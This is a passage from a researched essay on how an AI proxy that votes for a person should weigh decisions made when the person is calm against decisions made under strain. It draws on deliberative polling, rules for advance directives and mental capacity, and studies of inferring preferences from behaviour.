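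By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that random error in the choices fell by 70 per cent. They found no systematic change in how much risk students wanted to take, though that estimate was imprecise. If political choices changed in the same way when people reconsidered them, a proxy that learned from reconsidered votes would be more accurate but no more cautious or generous.

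People can also become more consistent without anyone explaining a rule. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that violations of most rules were less common in the last round of an experiment than in the first. The share of people who broke the mixing rule fell from 32 to 25 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the improvement that appears to come from reflection may therefore come from practice.

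Most of these rules concern choices made in the same circumstances. Ana's two votes on the courtyard don't break them, because her circumstances changed between Sunday and Thursday. A proxy that showed her the two votes should let her answer that both were right, as Benjamin and colleagues let their participants do.

### Deliberative polling

Political scientists have tried something similar with real policies, using deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing material with arguments on each side, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Participants then retake the survey. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

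*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13, each with a moderator. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people didn't attend but answered the same questions at about the same times.

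Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. At least 15 per cent of each party chose the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the rest leaned the same way as their party's extreme. After the weekend the parties were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway, as with the hungry gamblers, so the control group is needed to tell how much of the change came from the weekend.

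Many people's answers on policy changed after the weekend's three days of discussion, and a proxy trained on their original answers would have voted differently on some proposals from one trained on their later answers. Moving closer to the other party does not necessarily mean judging better, because someone who thinks hard about immigration may end up more certain of a position at one end of the scale.

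### Reflection, group pressure and briefing material

Critics object that participants may have changed their minds because they went along with their group or because the briefing material steered them, rather than because they reflected. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the groups never had to agree and that participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views also checked the material for balance. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information hardly changed their views.

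That last point answers the objection about the briefing material but makes the objection about the group harder to dismiss. If reading changes little, most of the change must come from the discussions, where social pressure would act. Confidential answers protect people who privately disagree with their group, but they do less for people who have come to like the others at the table and want to agree with them.

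The make-up of a group can affect how its members' opinions change. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group consisted of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. After the discussions, people's private opinions were more extreme, and the two cities' views were further apart. Deliberative polls mix people with different views and use moderators partly to prevent this.

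Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 deliberative polls and found no general tendency for groups to become uniform or extreme, or to move towards the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, was one of the researchers, but the analysis covered many groups, and its results make simple conformity an unlikely explanation for most of the change in participants' views.

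Talking may also matter less than Fishkin and colleagues suggest. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer followed an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Most of the change in the jurors' attitudes came while visiting the site, reading and hearing from experts, before the main discussions among themselves. The jury was very small, so this is weak evidence against the larger polls. It matters whether information and reflection or group discussion changes people's minds, because a proxy could much more easily give its principal reading and time to think than find a dozen strangers for them to talk to.

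Participants may also learn things from strangers that they can't learn from reading. In Dallas, conservative professionals talked with homeless people, and people on low incomes talked with corporate executives. In the snack experiments, calm people were poor at imagining hunger or craving, and listening to someone who has slept on the street might correct part of that error. The strangers' influence is more than social pressure, though it isn't pure reflection.

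### Whether the changes last

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again about a year later. The two groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. According to *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, the weekend also had large effects on turnout.

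Changes of opinion on particular policies seem to last less well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, says that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and one of its discussion questions is worded as if they later returned to their old views. In a later America in One Room poll, on voting and elections, Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the event, but three months later it had fallen to 38 per cent, losing more than half of the gain.

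Participants who returned to their old views after the event may have forgotten the arguments, or they may have gone back to friends and news sources that favoured those views. If they forgot the arguments, their answers from the end of the event are more likely to count as considered decisions than their later ones. This is less clear if their friends influenced them, because the friends may have supplied good arguments that the briefing left out. A proxy that stored only the answers from the end of the event would keep voting for views that many participants had since dropped, so it would at least need to ask them again.

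### Which self observers think is real

Researchers who use revision experiments or deliberative polls give more weight to the answers people reach after more thought. Some philosophers hold that a decision is more a person's own if they approve of it on reflection. Psychologists who study the "true self" have found that people's intuitions about who someone else really is follow a different pattern.

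In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe gave people short descriptions of someone's behaviour and asked whether it came from that person's true self. Participants were more likely to say it did when they thought the behaviour was morally good, and what they thought was good depended on their own politics.

In one of the experiments, participants read about a man named Mark whose beliefs conflicted with his feelings. Some read that he believed homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Others read that he believed same-sex relationships were acceptable but had negative feelings about them. Participants did not consistently place Mark's true self in either his beliefs or his feelings. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to place it in whichever of the two accepted homosexuality.

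De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found the same tendency to see the true self as good among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, so it is unlikely to be just American. They found it even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes trust quick choices more than careful ones. *Deciding to Be Authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) found that people recommend intuition over deliberation for some kinds of decision, especially when being true to oneself matters. In *Feeling Certain*, Maglio and Reich (2019) asked people to choose either by their feelings or by deliberating. Those who relied on feelings saw more of their true selves in their choices and held to them with more certainty. A proxy that gave extra weight to the votes its principal felt surest about could therefore favour gut reactions.

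This shows that third parties are poor judges of which decisions are really someone's own, not that people lack a true self or that reflection is worthless. If Ana's neighbours had to say which of her two votes on the courtyard came from the real Ana, those who wanted it closed would probably choose Thursday's, and those who hold parties there would choose Sunday's. A developer labelling her votes for training could have the same bias.

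## How medicine and law choose between calm and strained decisions

Hospitals and courts often have to choose between a person's conflicting decisions. A patient who refused a drug last year may ask for it now, and the doctor can follow only one decision. Their rules favour the calm decision less often than one might expect, and mostly when the person has lost the ability to decide.

### Anaesthesia before, during and after labour

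Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked fewer than two dozen women before, during and after labour how they weighed avoiding pain in childbirth against avoiding anaesthesia. About a month before the birth and in early labour, the women leaned towards avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour they shifted towards avoiding pain, and about a month after the birth they had shifted back.

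His explanation was that people discount delayed outcomes. Suppose a woman values pain relief at 60 and a drug-free birth at 100, but relief comes at once and the satisfaction of a drug-free birth an hour later. Under the discounting formula from the stress studies, with a k of 1 per hour, the drug-free birth is worth only 50 to her during labour, so she asks for relief. A month earlier, both outcomes are so far off that the extra hour hardly matters, and she prefers the drug-free birth.

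The women may also have underestimated the pain, which would be an example of the hot-cold empathy gap. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Loewenstein notes that women who had given birth before also changed their minds. The women gave both calm answers when they were not in pain, and by the second their memory of it may have faded, so the two answers shouldn't count as a majority against the one from labour.

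Maternity wards generally follow the decision made under strain. When a woman who planned a birth without drugs asks for an epidural in labour, staff normally give her one if it is safe and available, because she can still make decisions and she is the one in pain.

### Treatment preferences when health changes

In an advance directive, people state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. The directive is useful only if those preferences last. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked 5,711 patients about their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their minds about matters such as resuscitation or where they wanted to die.

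These figures may understate how stable preferences are. The review would count a patient who gave the same answer six times out of seven as having changed, and it used the highest rate of change when a study reported several. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions, but did not vary significantly with the length of follow-up. That looks more like fluctuating or inconsistent answers than a steady drift away from an old view, though 15 studies are too few to settle it.

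Changes in preference are less common among people who are not seriously ill. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported whether they had asked in their living wills to limit treatment. About 12 per cent changed that preference over eight years.

Emotion and illness were linked to different changes in what seriously ill patients wanted. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, hopelessness was associated with a shift towards preferring comfort over longer life. Distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, with some switching to home and others to an institution. One study found that patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment, but that is a problem of information rather than strain. Murali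 and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on a document.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some people with severe episodic illnesses want an earlier decision to override a later one. In a self-binding directive, a person consents to compulsory treatment during a future crisis and tells clinicians to ignore any refusal at that time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, people can't revoke them in the circumstances they wrote them for.

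The Netherlands has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. Under a version of the law on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their own interests may draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for their care. The directive states which circumstances should trigger compulsory care, what that care may include, how long it may last and when the directive expires. An independent doctor or other approved expert assesses whether the person is able to make the directive, and then the person, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign it. Withdrawing it requires the same steps, so a person can't withdraw it on their own during a manic episode.

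Before the directive can take effect, a public prosecutor must petition a judge, who hears the patient, if the patient is able and willing, and the patient's lawyer. The prosecutor may take up to four weeks to prepare the petition, and the judge must decide within three working days of receiving it. The judge applies the same test as in other cases of compulsory care, which requires a risk of serious harm and no workable voluntary or milder alternative. There is no ordinary appeal against the judge's decision.

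van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most valued the control that directives gave patients. In some cases, having a directive was enough to persuade a patient to continue treatment voluntarily. However, a crisis could develop faster than the courts acted, and one hospital ward learned of a patient's directive only a week after admitting her.

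The people involved also disagreed about when a directive should take effect. One woman's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell where that ended and illness began. Another patient's sister warned clinicians that the patient was becoming ill, but they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. The sister turned out to be right within weeks. Clinicians in these cases know the patient and have been trained to recognise the illness. A proxy that had to detect exhaustion from a few messages would have much less evidence.

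Support for self-binding directives is high among people who might use them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom. Of 932 respondents, 77 per cent endorsed the directives, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent rejected them. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. Several described the ill self as a different person.

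Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40 per cent believed their thinking when ill was still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed mania, got a lot done during it and expected psychiatrists to insist on treating it anyway.

The survey probably overstates support. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel one for carers, and respondents first read that some people think such statements are a good idea. Most respondents were probably also well when they answered, so the result mainly shows how people, when well, would settle a conflict between what they want when well and what they want when ill. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which many patients later thought their compulsory treatment had been justified, but those patients were also looking back after the crisis.

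Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost the ability to decide about treatment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes a stronger version that binds a patient who is probably still legally competent. Letting Ana's Sunday vote override her Thursday vote would require this stronger version, because she is only tired and has not lost the ability to decide.

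### Tiredness and mental capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence that they can't. People lack capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary, leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise choice is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

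Stress and tiredness can therefore matter, but only in extreme cases. In *Re MB* (1997), which predates the Act, a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but panicked and refused each time she faced the anaesthetist's needle. The Court of Appeal held that her fear had temporarily left her unable to decide. It also said that shock, fatigue, pain or drugs can remove capacity, but only when they are severe enough to take away the ability to decide.

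Ana is nowhere near this threshold after four night shifts. She can understand the courtyard rule, remember it long enough to vote, and weigh quiet evenings against her other interests. She skims past the laundry clause, but she is able to understand it.

Some people have capacity at certain times and not at others. Anyone deciding for them has to consider whether they are likely to regain it, and if the decision can wait, it usually should. Waiting is harder when decisions keep arising. In a 2012 case about an elderly man with dementia, Mr Justice Hedley distinguished a single act, such as making a will, from managing one's affairs, which makes continuous and sometimes urgent demands. The man had good periods, but the judge found that he lacked capacity to manage his affairs in general.

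The Act also lets adults refuse treatment in advance, but they can withdraw the refusal at any time while they have capacity, usually without putting it in writing. A person who is tired but still has capacity can therefore reverse a decision they made after careful thought. The refusal also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that unforeseen circumstances would have changed the person's decision.

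### Cooling-off periods and duress

The law also protects people from hasty decisions without judging their state of mind. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers usually have 14 days to cancel a purchase made online or from a doorstep seller, and they don't have to give a reason. The right depends on how the sale took place, which is easy to check, and buyers decide for themselves whether to cancel. A cooperative could offer something similar by letting members change their votes until the ballot closes.

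Duress is different because courts look for a wrong by the other party as well as distress in the person who signed the contract. Someone who signs because of a threat to hurt them can escape the contract, but someone who signs because they are desperate for money usually can't, unless the other party applied illegitimate pressure. Similarly, a tenant's vote would be suspect if her landlord had threatened her to get it, but not if she voted for a rent rebate because she was worried about the rent.

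A person who makes a contract while drunk can still approve it once sober. In *Matthews v Baxter* (1873), a man who had agreed to buy property at an auction while drunk confirmed the purchase when sober, then tried to back out. The court held him to it. Similarly, a proxy could ask the principal later about a vote cast under stress, hunger or fatigue, and keep it in the training data if they still approve.

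The law comes closest to dealing with hunger and lost sleep in its rules for police interviews. In England and Wales, a detained suspect should normally get at least eight hours' continuous rest in any 24, and interviewers should break for meals. Without such rules, police could use their power over suspects to exhaust them into confessing. The rules improve the conditions before a person speaks, which is easier than working out afterwards which statements fatigue affected.

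### Dworkin, Dresser and the earlier self

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for honouring an earlier decision. His example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She reread the same pages of mysteries and painted nearly the same picture every day. Dworkin imagined that before her dementia she had signed a document refusing treatment for any later life-threatening illness, and asked whether doctors should treat her if she then caught pneumonia.

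Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so on his view her earlier decision still has authority. Others might have good reasons to treat her pneumonia, but doing so would violate her autonomy.

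Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had earlier criticised Ulysses contracts, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that the present patient is the one doctors can help or harm, and Margo enjoys her life. She also argued that many people take life as it comes and never form the overall plan that Dworkin's argument relies on. Those who do sign directives may know little about dementia and wrongly expect it to be miserable. Dresser also doubted that the signer and the later patient with severe dementia are always the same person in the sense that matters.

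Her point about information is the strongest of these for someone building a proxy, because a person can make a calm decision about a situation they misunderstand. But it applies less to Ana, who has worked many night shifts.

Dworkin's argument also gives little support for overriding Ana's Thursday vote. It applies to people who have lost the general capacity to direct their own lives, and he accepted that a competent change of mind cancels an earlier decision. He also thought that autonomy protects weak or capricious choices. Ana still has that general capacity on Thursday, so by his account her vote is a new exercise of autonomy.

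### A model trained on one patient

When patients can't decide and have left no directive, a relative often has to choose for them. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, the relative in many countries should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they could still decide. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

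In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to predict which treatment a patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then base each prediction on the answers of people similar to the patient. Critics objected that this would ignore the patient's own reasons.

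In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor, the P4, made by retraining a language model on material from the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, describes this material as the patient's digital footprint, including social media. The P4 is still a proposal, but it is the closest medical counterpart to a governance proxy.

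*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes the goal of such prediction as matching care to the values that patients held when they were last autonomous. That specifies a time but leaves the patient's state of mind open. A patient may have spent their last competent weeks in hospital, frightened and in pain. Decisions from those weeks would be the most recent and the best informed about the illness, but also the most strained. Ten years of the patient's messages would mostly date from when they were healthy and had never faced the illness.

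Substituted judgement does not settle which of these records to use. Someone who wrote at 50 that they would never accept dialysis might accept it at 70 with failing kidneys and a new grandchild, so the model would have to predict a decision that is not in its data. Patients could say in advance which records the model should trust, but that instruction could go out of date like any other directive. Dresser's objection also still applies to patients like Margo, who are awake and have wishes now.

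### How a vote differs from a treatment decision

A patient who refuses dialysis bears most of the consequences, which is a large part of why doctors respect refusals they think are foolish. Other people can also be harmed, especially in a psychiatric crisis, and Dutch judges take that harm into account. A vote, however, is meant to affect other people. If Ana's proxy votes on Thursday evening according to the view she held on Sunday, her neighbours are bound by a rule that she might not support at the time of the vote, and they never agreed that her calmer view should count for more.

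A vote's effect on others can also be a reason to prefer considered votes, since people who decide for their neighbours arguably owe them some care. But a cooperative that accepted this would have to expect the same care from every member, including those who vote in person after sleeping badly.

A patient in a coma can't say what they want, and withholding treatment also has consequences, so somebody has to choose. Ana, by contrast, can say what she wants on Thursday, though whether she may overrule her proxy is a separate question. If nobody can reach her, the proxy can abstain, so that she loses one vote but isn't assigned a view she hasn't expressed.

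English law also treats voting differently from medical treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act, people can authorise a relative to consent to surgery for them if they lose capacity. But the Act does not let anyone decide how another person votes in a public election or referendum, even when that person has lost capacity completely (section 29).

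## What can be inferred from choices made in different states

Doctors and judges can usually talk to the person whose decision is in question, but a proxy may have only a log of past votes. Even if every vote were reliably labeled calm or strained, the builder would learn how the person votes in each state but not why, because several explanations can fit the same votes exactly.

### An invented voter and a bus levy

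The logistic model that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues fitted to gambles in their cold-water experiment can describe votes as well. Rearranged, it is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = μ × d

P is the probability of choosing an option. As before, μ is the person's consistency and d is the difference in value. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing the option, which is zero when P is 50 per cent, positive when P is higher and negative when it is lower.

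A hypothetical voter faces a series of similar proposals for a levy to pay for buses. She backs 80 per cent of them when calm and 60 per cent when strained, so her log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0.405, which is 0.29 times the calm figure. The drop could come entirely from choosing less consistently, with μ at 0.29 of its calm level, or entirely from wanting the levy less, with d at 0.29 of its calm level. It could also come from both, for example with μ at 0.5 and d at 0.58 of their calm levels. The formula contains only the product of μ and d, so no number of levy votes can distinguish these explanations.

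If strain only makes a person less consistent in voting on a levy, the votes she casts under strain are weaker evidence of the same preference, and the proxy's builder can give them less weight. If strain makes her want the levy less, the builder has to decide whether that weaker preference should count.

Her votes on other subjects could help show whether strain changed her view of the levy or made all her choices less consistent. Suppose she supports longer library hours 90 per cent of the time when calm. If strain cut her consistency on everything to 0.29, that support would fall to 66 per cent, while her support for something she usually opposes might rise from 20 per cent to 40. If only her levy votes change, a general loss of consistency is a poor explanation. However, if her votes change on every issue, the numbers would be exactly the same whether exhaustion made her care less about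 each issue or choose less consistently. Strain may also affect her consistency unevenly, since a tired person might read a short question properly and skim a long one.

The log is also likely to be too small to compare the two states reliably. With 20 levy votes in each state, the gap between 80 and 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 14 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Few people will ever cast 20 votes on one kind of proposal while under strain.

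### When strained support falls below half

If support were instead 70 per cent when calm and 20 per cent when strained, noise alone couldn't explain the drop, because it pulls support towards 50 per cent but never past it. Something else must be making the strained voter more likely to vote "no".

Her preference may have changed, perhaps because money is tight in the weeks when she is most stressed. Or she may have a systematic bias, such as a tendency to tick "no" when she is tired, whatever the question. A builder can represent such a bias by adding a constant to the log-odds, and here −2.23 would fit.

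Changing the question could help tell these apart. If the vote were on abolishing an existing levy, a habit of ticking "no" or a lean towards the status quo, like the one on long ballots, would keep the levy. A voter who had come to dislike the levy would vote to abolish it. Even then, people could disagree over whether a lean towards the status quo is a bias or sensible caution in someone too tired to read the proposal.

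The training mix determines the proxy's vote in this example. If a share s of the logged votes are strained, the voter's overall support for the levy is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.2s, or 0.7 − 0.5s, which equals one half when s is 0.4. A proxy that votes with the majority of its pooled data therefore backs the levy when 35 per cent of the votes are strained and opposes it when 45 per cent are, although the voter is the same. In the first example, where she backed the levy 80 and 60 per cent of the time, no mix would change the proxy's vote. A builder with labelled data could start by finding the issues on which the considered and strained majorities differ, and these may be few.

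The proxy could catch some of these cases by asking the voter whenever her recorded support was between 40 and 60 per cent. It would then ask about the levy if strained votes made up 20 to 60 per cent of her record. Without asking, it would still vote yes if they made up 10 per cent and no if they made up 70 per cent.

The builder could avoid pooling decisions from different states by having the proxy predict the person's vote separately for each state. The proxy would then have two good forecasts but still need a rule for choosing between them. The builder could also prompt a language model to act as the person's trustee and weigh the two states itself, but then the model would supply the rule.

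### Why a complete record would not be enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that replacing the simple formula in the levy example with a better one would not reveal what the voter really wants, even with a complete record. The paper describes a person with two components. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to work out both components from it.

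Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

Some of the explanations this allows are absurd. The levy voter might want nothing at all and vote by reflex. She might be perfectly rational and have wanted every vote she cast, yes when calm and no when strained. Or she might be perfectly irrational and have voted against what she wanted every time. An AI that acted on the wrong explanation could serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that one can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

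Scientists often reject far-fetched explanations in favour of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure, the absurd explanations are fairly simple, because a program that already reproduces the voter's behaviour needs very little extra code to add that she wanted all of it. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

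Choosing the simplest explanation of her votes can't even establish whether she supports the levy. If we take any sensible account of her preferences and biases, and reverse both the preferences and the way the planner responds to them, the new account predicts the same votes and is about as simple. But it describes a supporter of the levy as an opponent who always votes against her own wishes.

The argument's strongest claim is that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal reasoning and present it as a conjecture. Both parts of the argument also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

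*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the same paper, adds that when two theories make identical predictions, new data never changes their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. A builder can therefore ignore the problem if the proxy only has to forecast votes, but not if the proxy is meant to treat some of those votes as errors.

### How far state labels help

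In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a person with a switch whose position labels the person's state. When it is off, the person behaves as usual, and when it is on, an AI has manipulated them into pursuing something else. The person either wants the same things in both positions or different things, and is either rational in both or only when the switch is off. Three of these four combinations fit the behaviour. The label rules out only a person who has the same wants and is rational in both positions, because that person's behaviour would not change.

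Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about manipulation, but their reasoning also applies to fatigue. Ana, the nurse in the housing cooperative, opposes closing the courtyard when rested and supports it after four night shifts. When exhausted, she may want something different and vote for it sensibly, or she may want the same thing as before and vote against it by mistake. The remaining possibility, though odd, is that her wants have changed and her reasoning has failed, but she happens to vote for what she now wants.

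The appendix assumes that the person is rational when the switch is off. Without that assumption, Ana's choices could also be explained by saying that she understands her interests when tired but not when rested. A label records which state she was in, but the builder still has to decide which state to treat as the standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as wanting something and pursuing it well, and observation can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions. The table shows how different assumptions lead to different conclusions about the voter who backs the levy 70 per cent of the time when calm and 20 per cent when strained. "Roughly rational" means she makes random errors but usually picks what she wants.

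| Assumption | Conclusion about the voter |
|---|---|
| Her values never change, and she is roughly rational when calm | She wants the levy, and strain biases her against it |
| Her values never change, and she is roughly rational when strained | She opposes the levy, and calm biases her towards it |
| She is roughly rational in both states | She wants the levy when calm and opposes it when strained |

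Most people would probably choose the first row. Some welfare economists go further and propose general rules for discarding choices made under certain conditions. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that requiring conditions such as time, full information and freedom from pressure is itself a preference about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional. The paper also cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, so a builder shouldn't assume that strong emotion always adds noise.

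Asking Ana which of her votes was a mistake would replace the builder's assumptions with her own. This is probably the best option when she is available, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions and the arguments they have just heard.

Information about how a person reached a decision can also help. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also named Alice, who matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. She matches the bet in both cases, but someone who could see her calculation would know which she wanted if they could tell which part of it was her estimate of winning.

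A voting app could collect a crude version of this evidence. If Ana closed the courtyard proposal after four seconds, she almost certainly didn't read the clause about locking the laundry room. This suggests she voted without knowing what the rule would do, though she might have voted the same way after reading it.

### Inferring preferences and weaknesses together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a working method based on assumptions of this kind. Many systems that learn preferences treat every departure from the best choice as random. Evans and colleagues instead assume that people can go wrong by having false beliefs or by giving too much weight to immediate rewards. They model the second error with the discounting formula from the stress studies.

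The method is Bayesian inference over many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, impatience and level of noise. It assigns each person a starting probability, then calculates how likely that person would be to behave as observed. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the probability of each possible person given the behaviour. Several explanations can remain plausible after this calculation.

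Their examples involve simulated people walking around a small map to find lunch. One person, also called Alice, sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

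In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the longer route to eat at the café once. A simple count suggests that they prefer doughnuts. The method gives a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open, or a plain preference for one branch. The method's three leading kinds of explanation matched the participants'. In the third,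 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent concluded that the walker preferred the café.

The third result is weak. Its margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. A bigger limitation of all three experiments is that the walkers were invented. They had no real preferences to check the method's inferences against, so the experiments could test only whether the method agrees with onlookers. Onlookers may share an assumption that doughnuts are a temptation and vegetables are not. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

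Beth's detour suggests where a proxy's builder might find better evidence. If Ana votes on Sunday rather than waiting until Thursday, when she expects to be tired, her timing is some evidence that she trusts her rested judgement more, though she may just expect to be busy. To use the method fully, a builder would also need a formula for how strain changes a vote. Discounting has a well-tested formula, but acute stress had little average effect on discounting in the laboratory experiments. Nobody has a comparable formula for how exhaustion changes the way someone reads a forty-page budget.

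### When more use means less value

Passive data, such as what people read and how long they spend on it, raises a related problem. Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices a revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model an online platform that relies on such inferences. The platform tries to please its users but can see only how long they stay.

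Each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q after each item that system 2 still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average. Time spent on each item costs W, the value of doing something else. If the user visits at all, the averages per visit are:

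Number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Value to system 2 = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that system 2 wanted. The second covers the extra items that only system 1 wanted, each of which costs W and gives system 2 nothing. The table uses invented values, v = 3 and W = 1.

| Chance that system 2 wants more (q) | Chance that system 1 continues (p) | Average items per visit | Value to system 2 |
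|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A visit of five items can therefore be worth either 1 or 10 to system 2, and the platform can't tell which from the visit's length. If the platform can change only p, visits are longest when their value to system 2 has fallen to zero. Use rises steadily up to that point, then stops because system 2 stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that long visits are always bad, because making content somewhat more tempting can help users if more tempting content is also more valuable.

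They suggest looking for evidence outside the visit, for example by asking users how satisfied they were or how long they had wanted to stay. For a proxy, this would mean asking people what they think of a policy instead of inferring it from what they read, since someone may spend hours reading furious posts about the bus levy and still intend to vote for it.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 holds the user's actual preferences. They acknowledge that one could say the user has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they side with the long-run self. That is reasonable for studying regret about wasted time, but the model can't be evidence that the long-run self has more authority, because that was a premise. If system 1's enjoyment counted too, some of the extra items would be a benefit. System 1 also doesn't correspond neatly to strain, since rested people scroll on impulse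 and exhausted people can think hard about a vote.

### Recovering the deliberate choice

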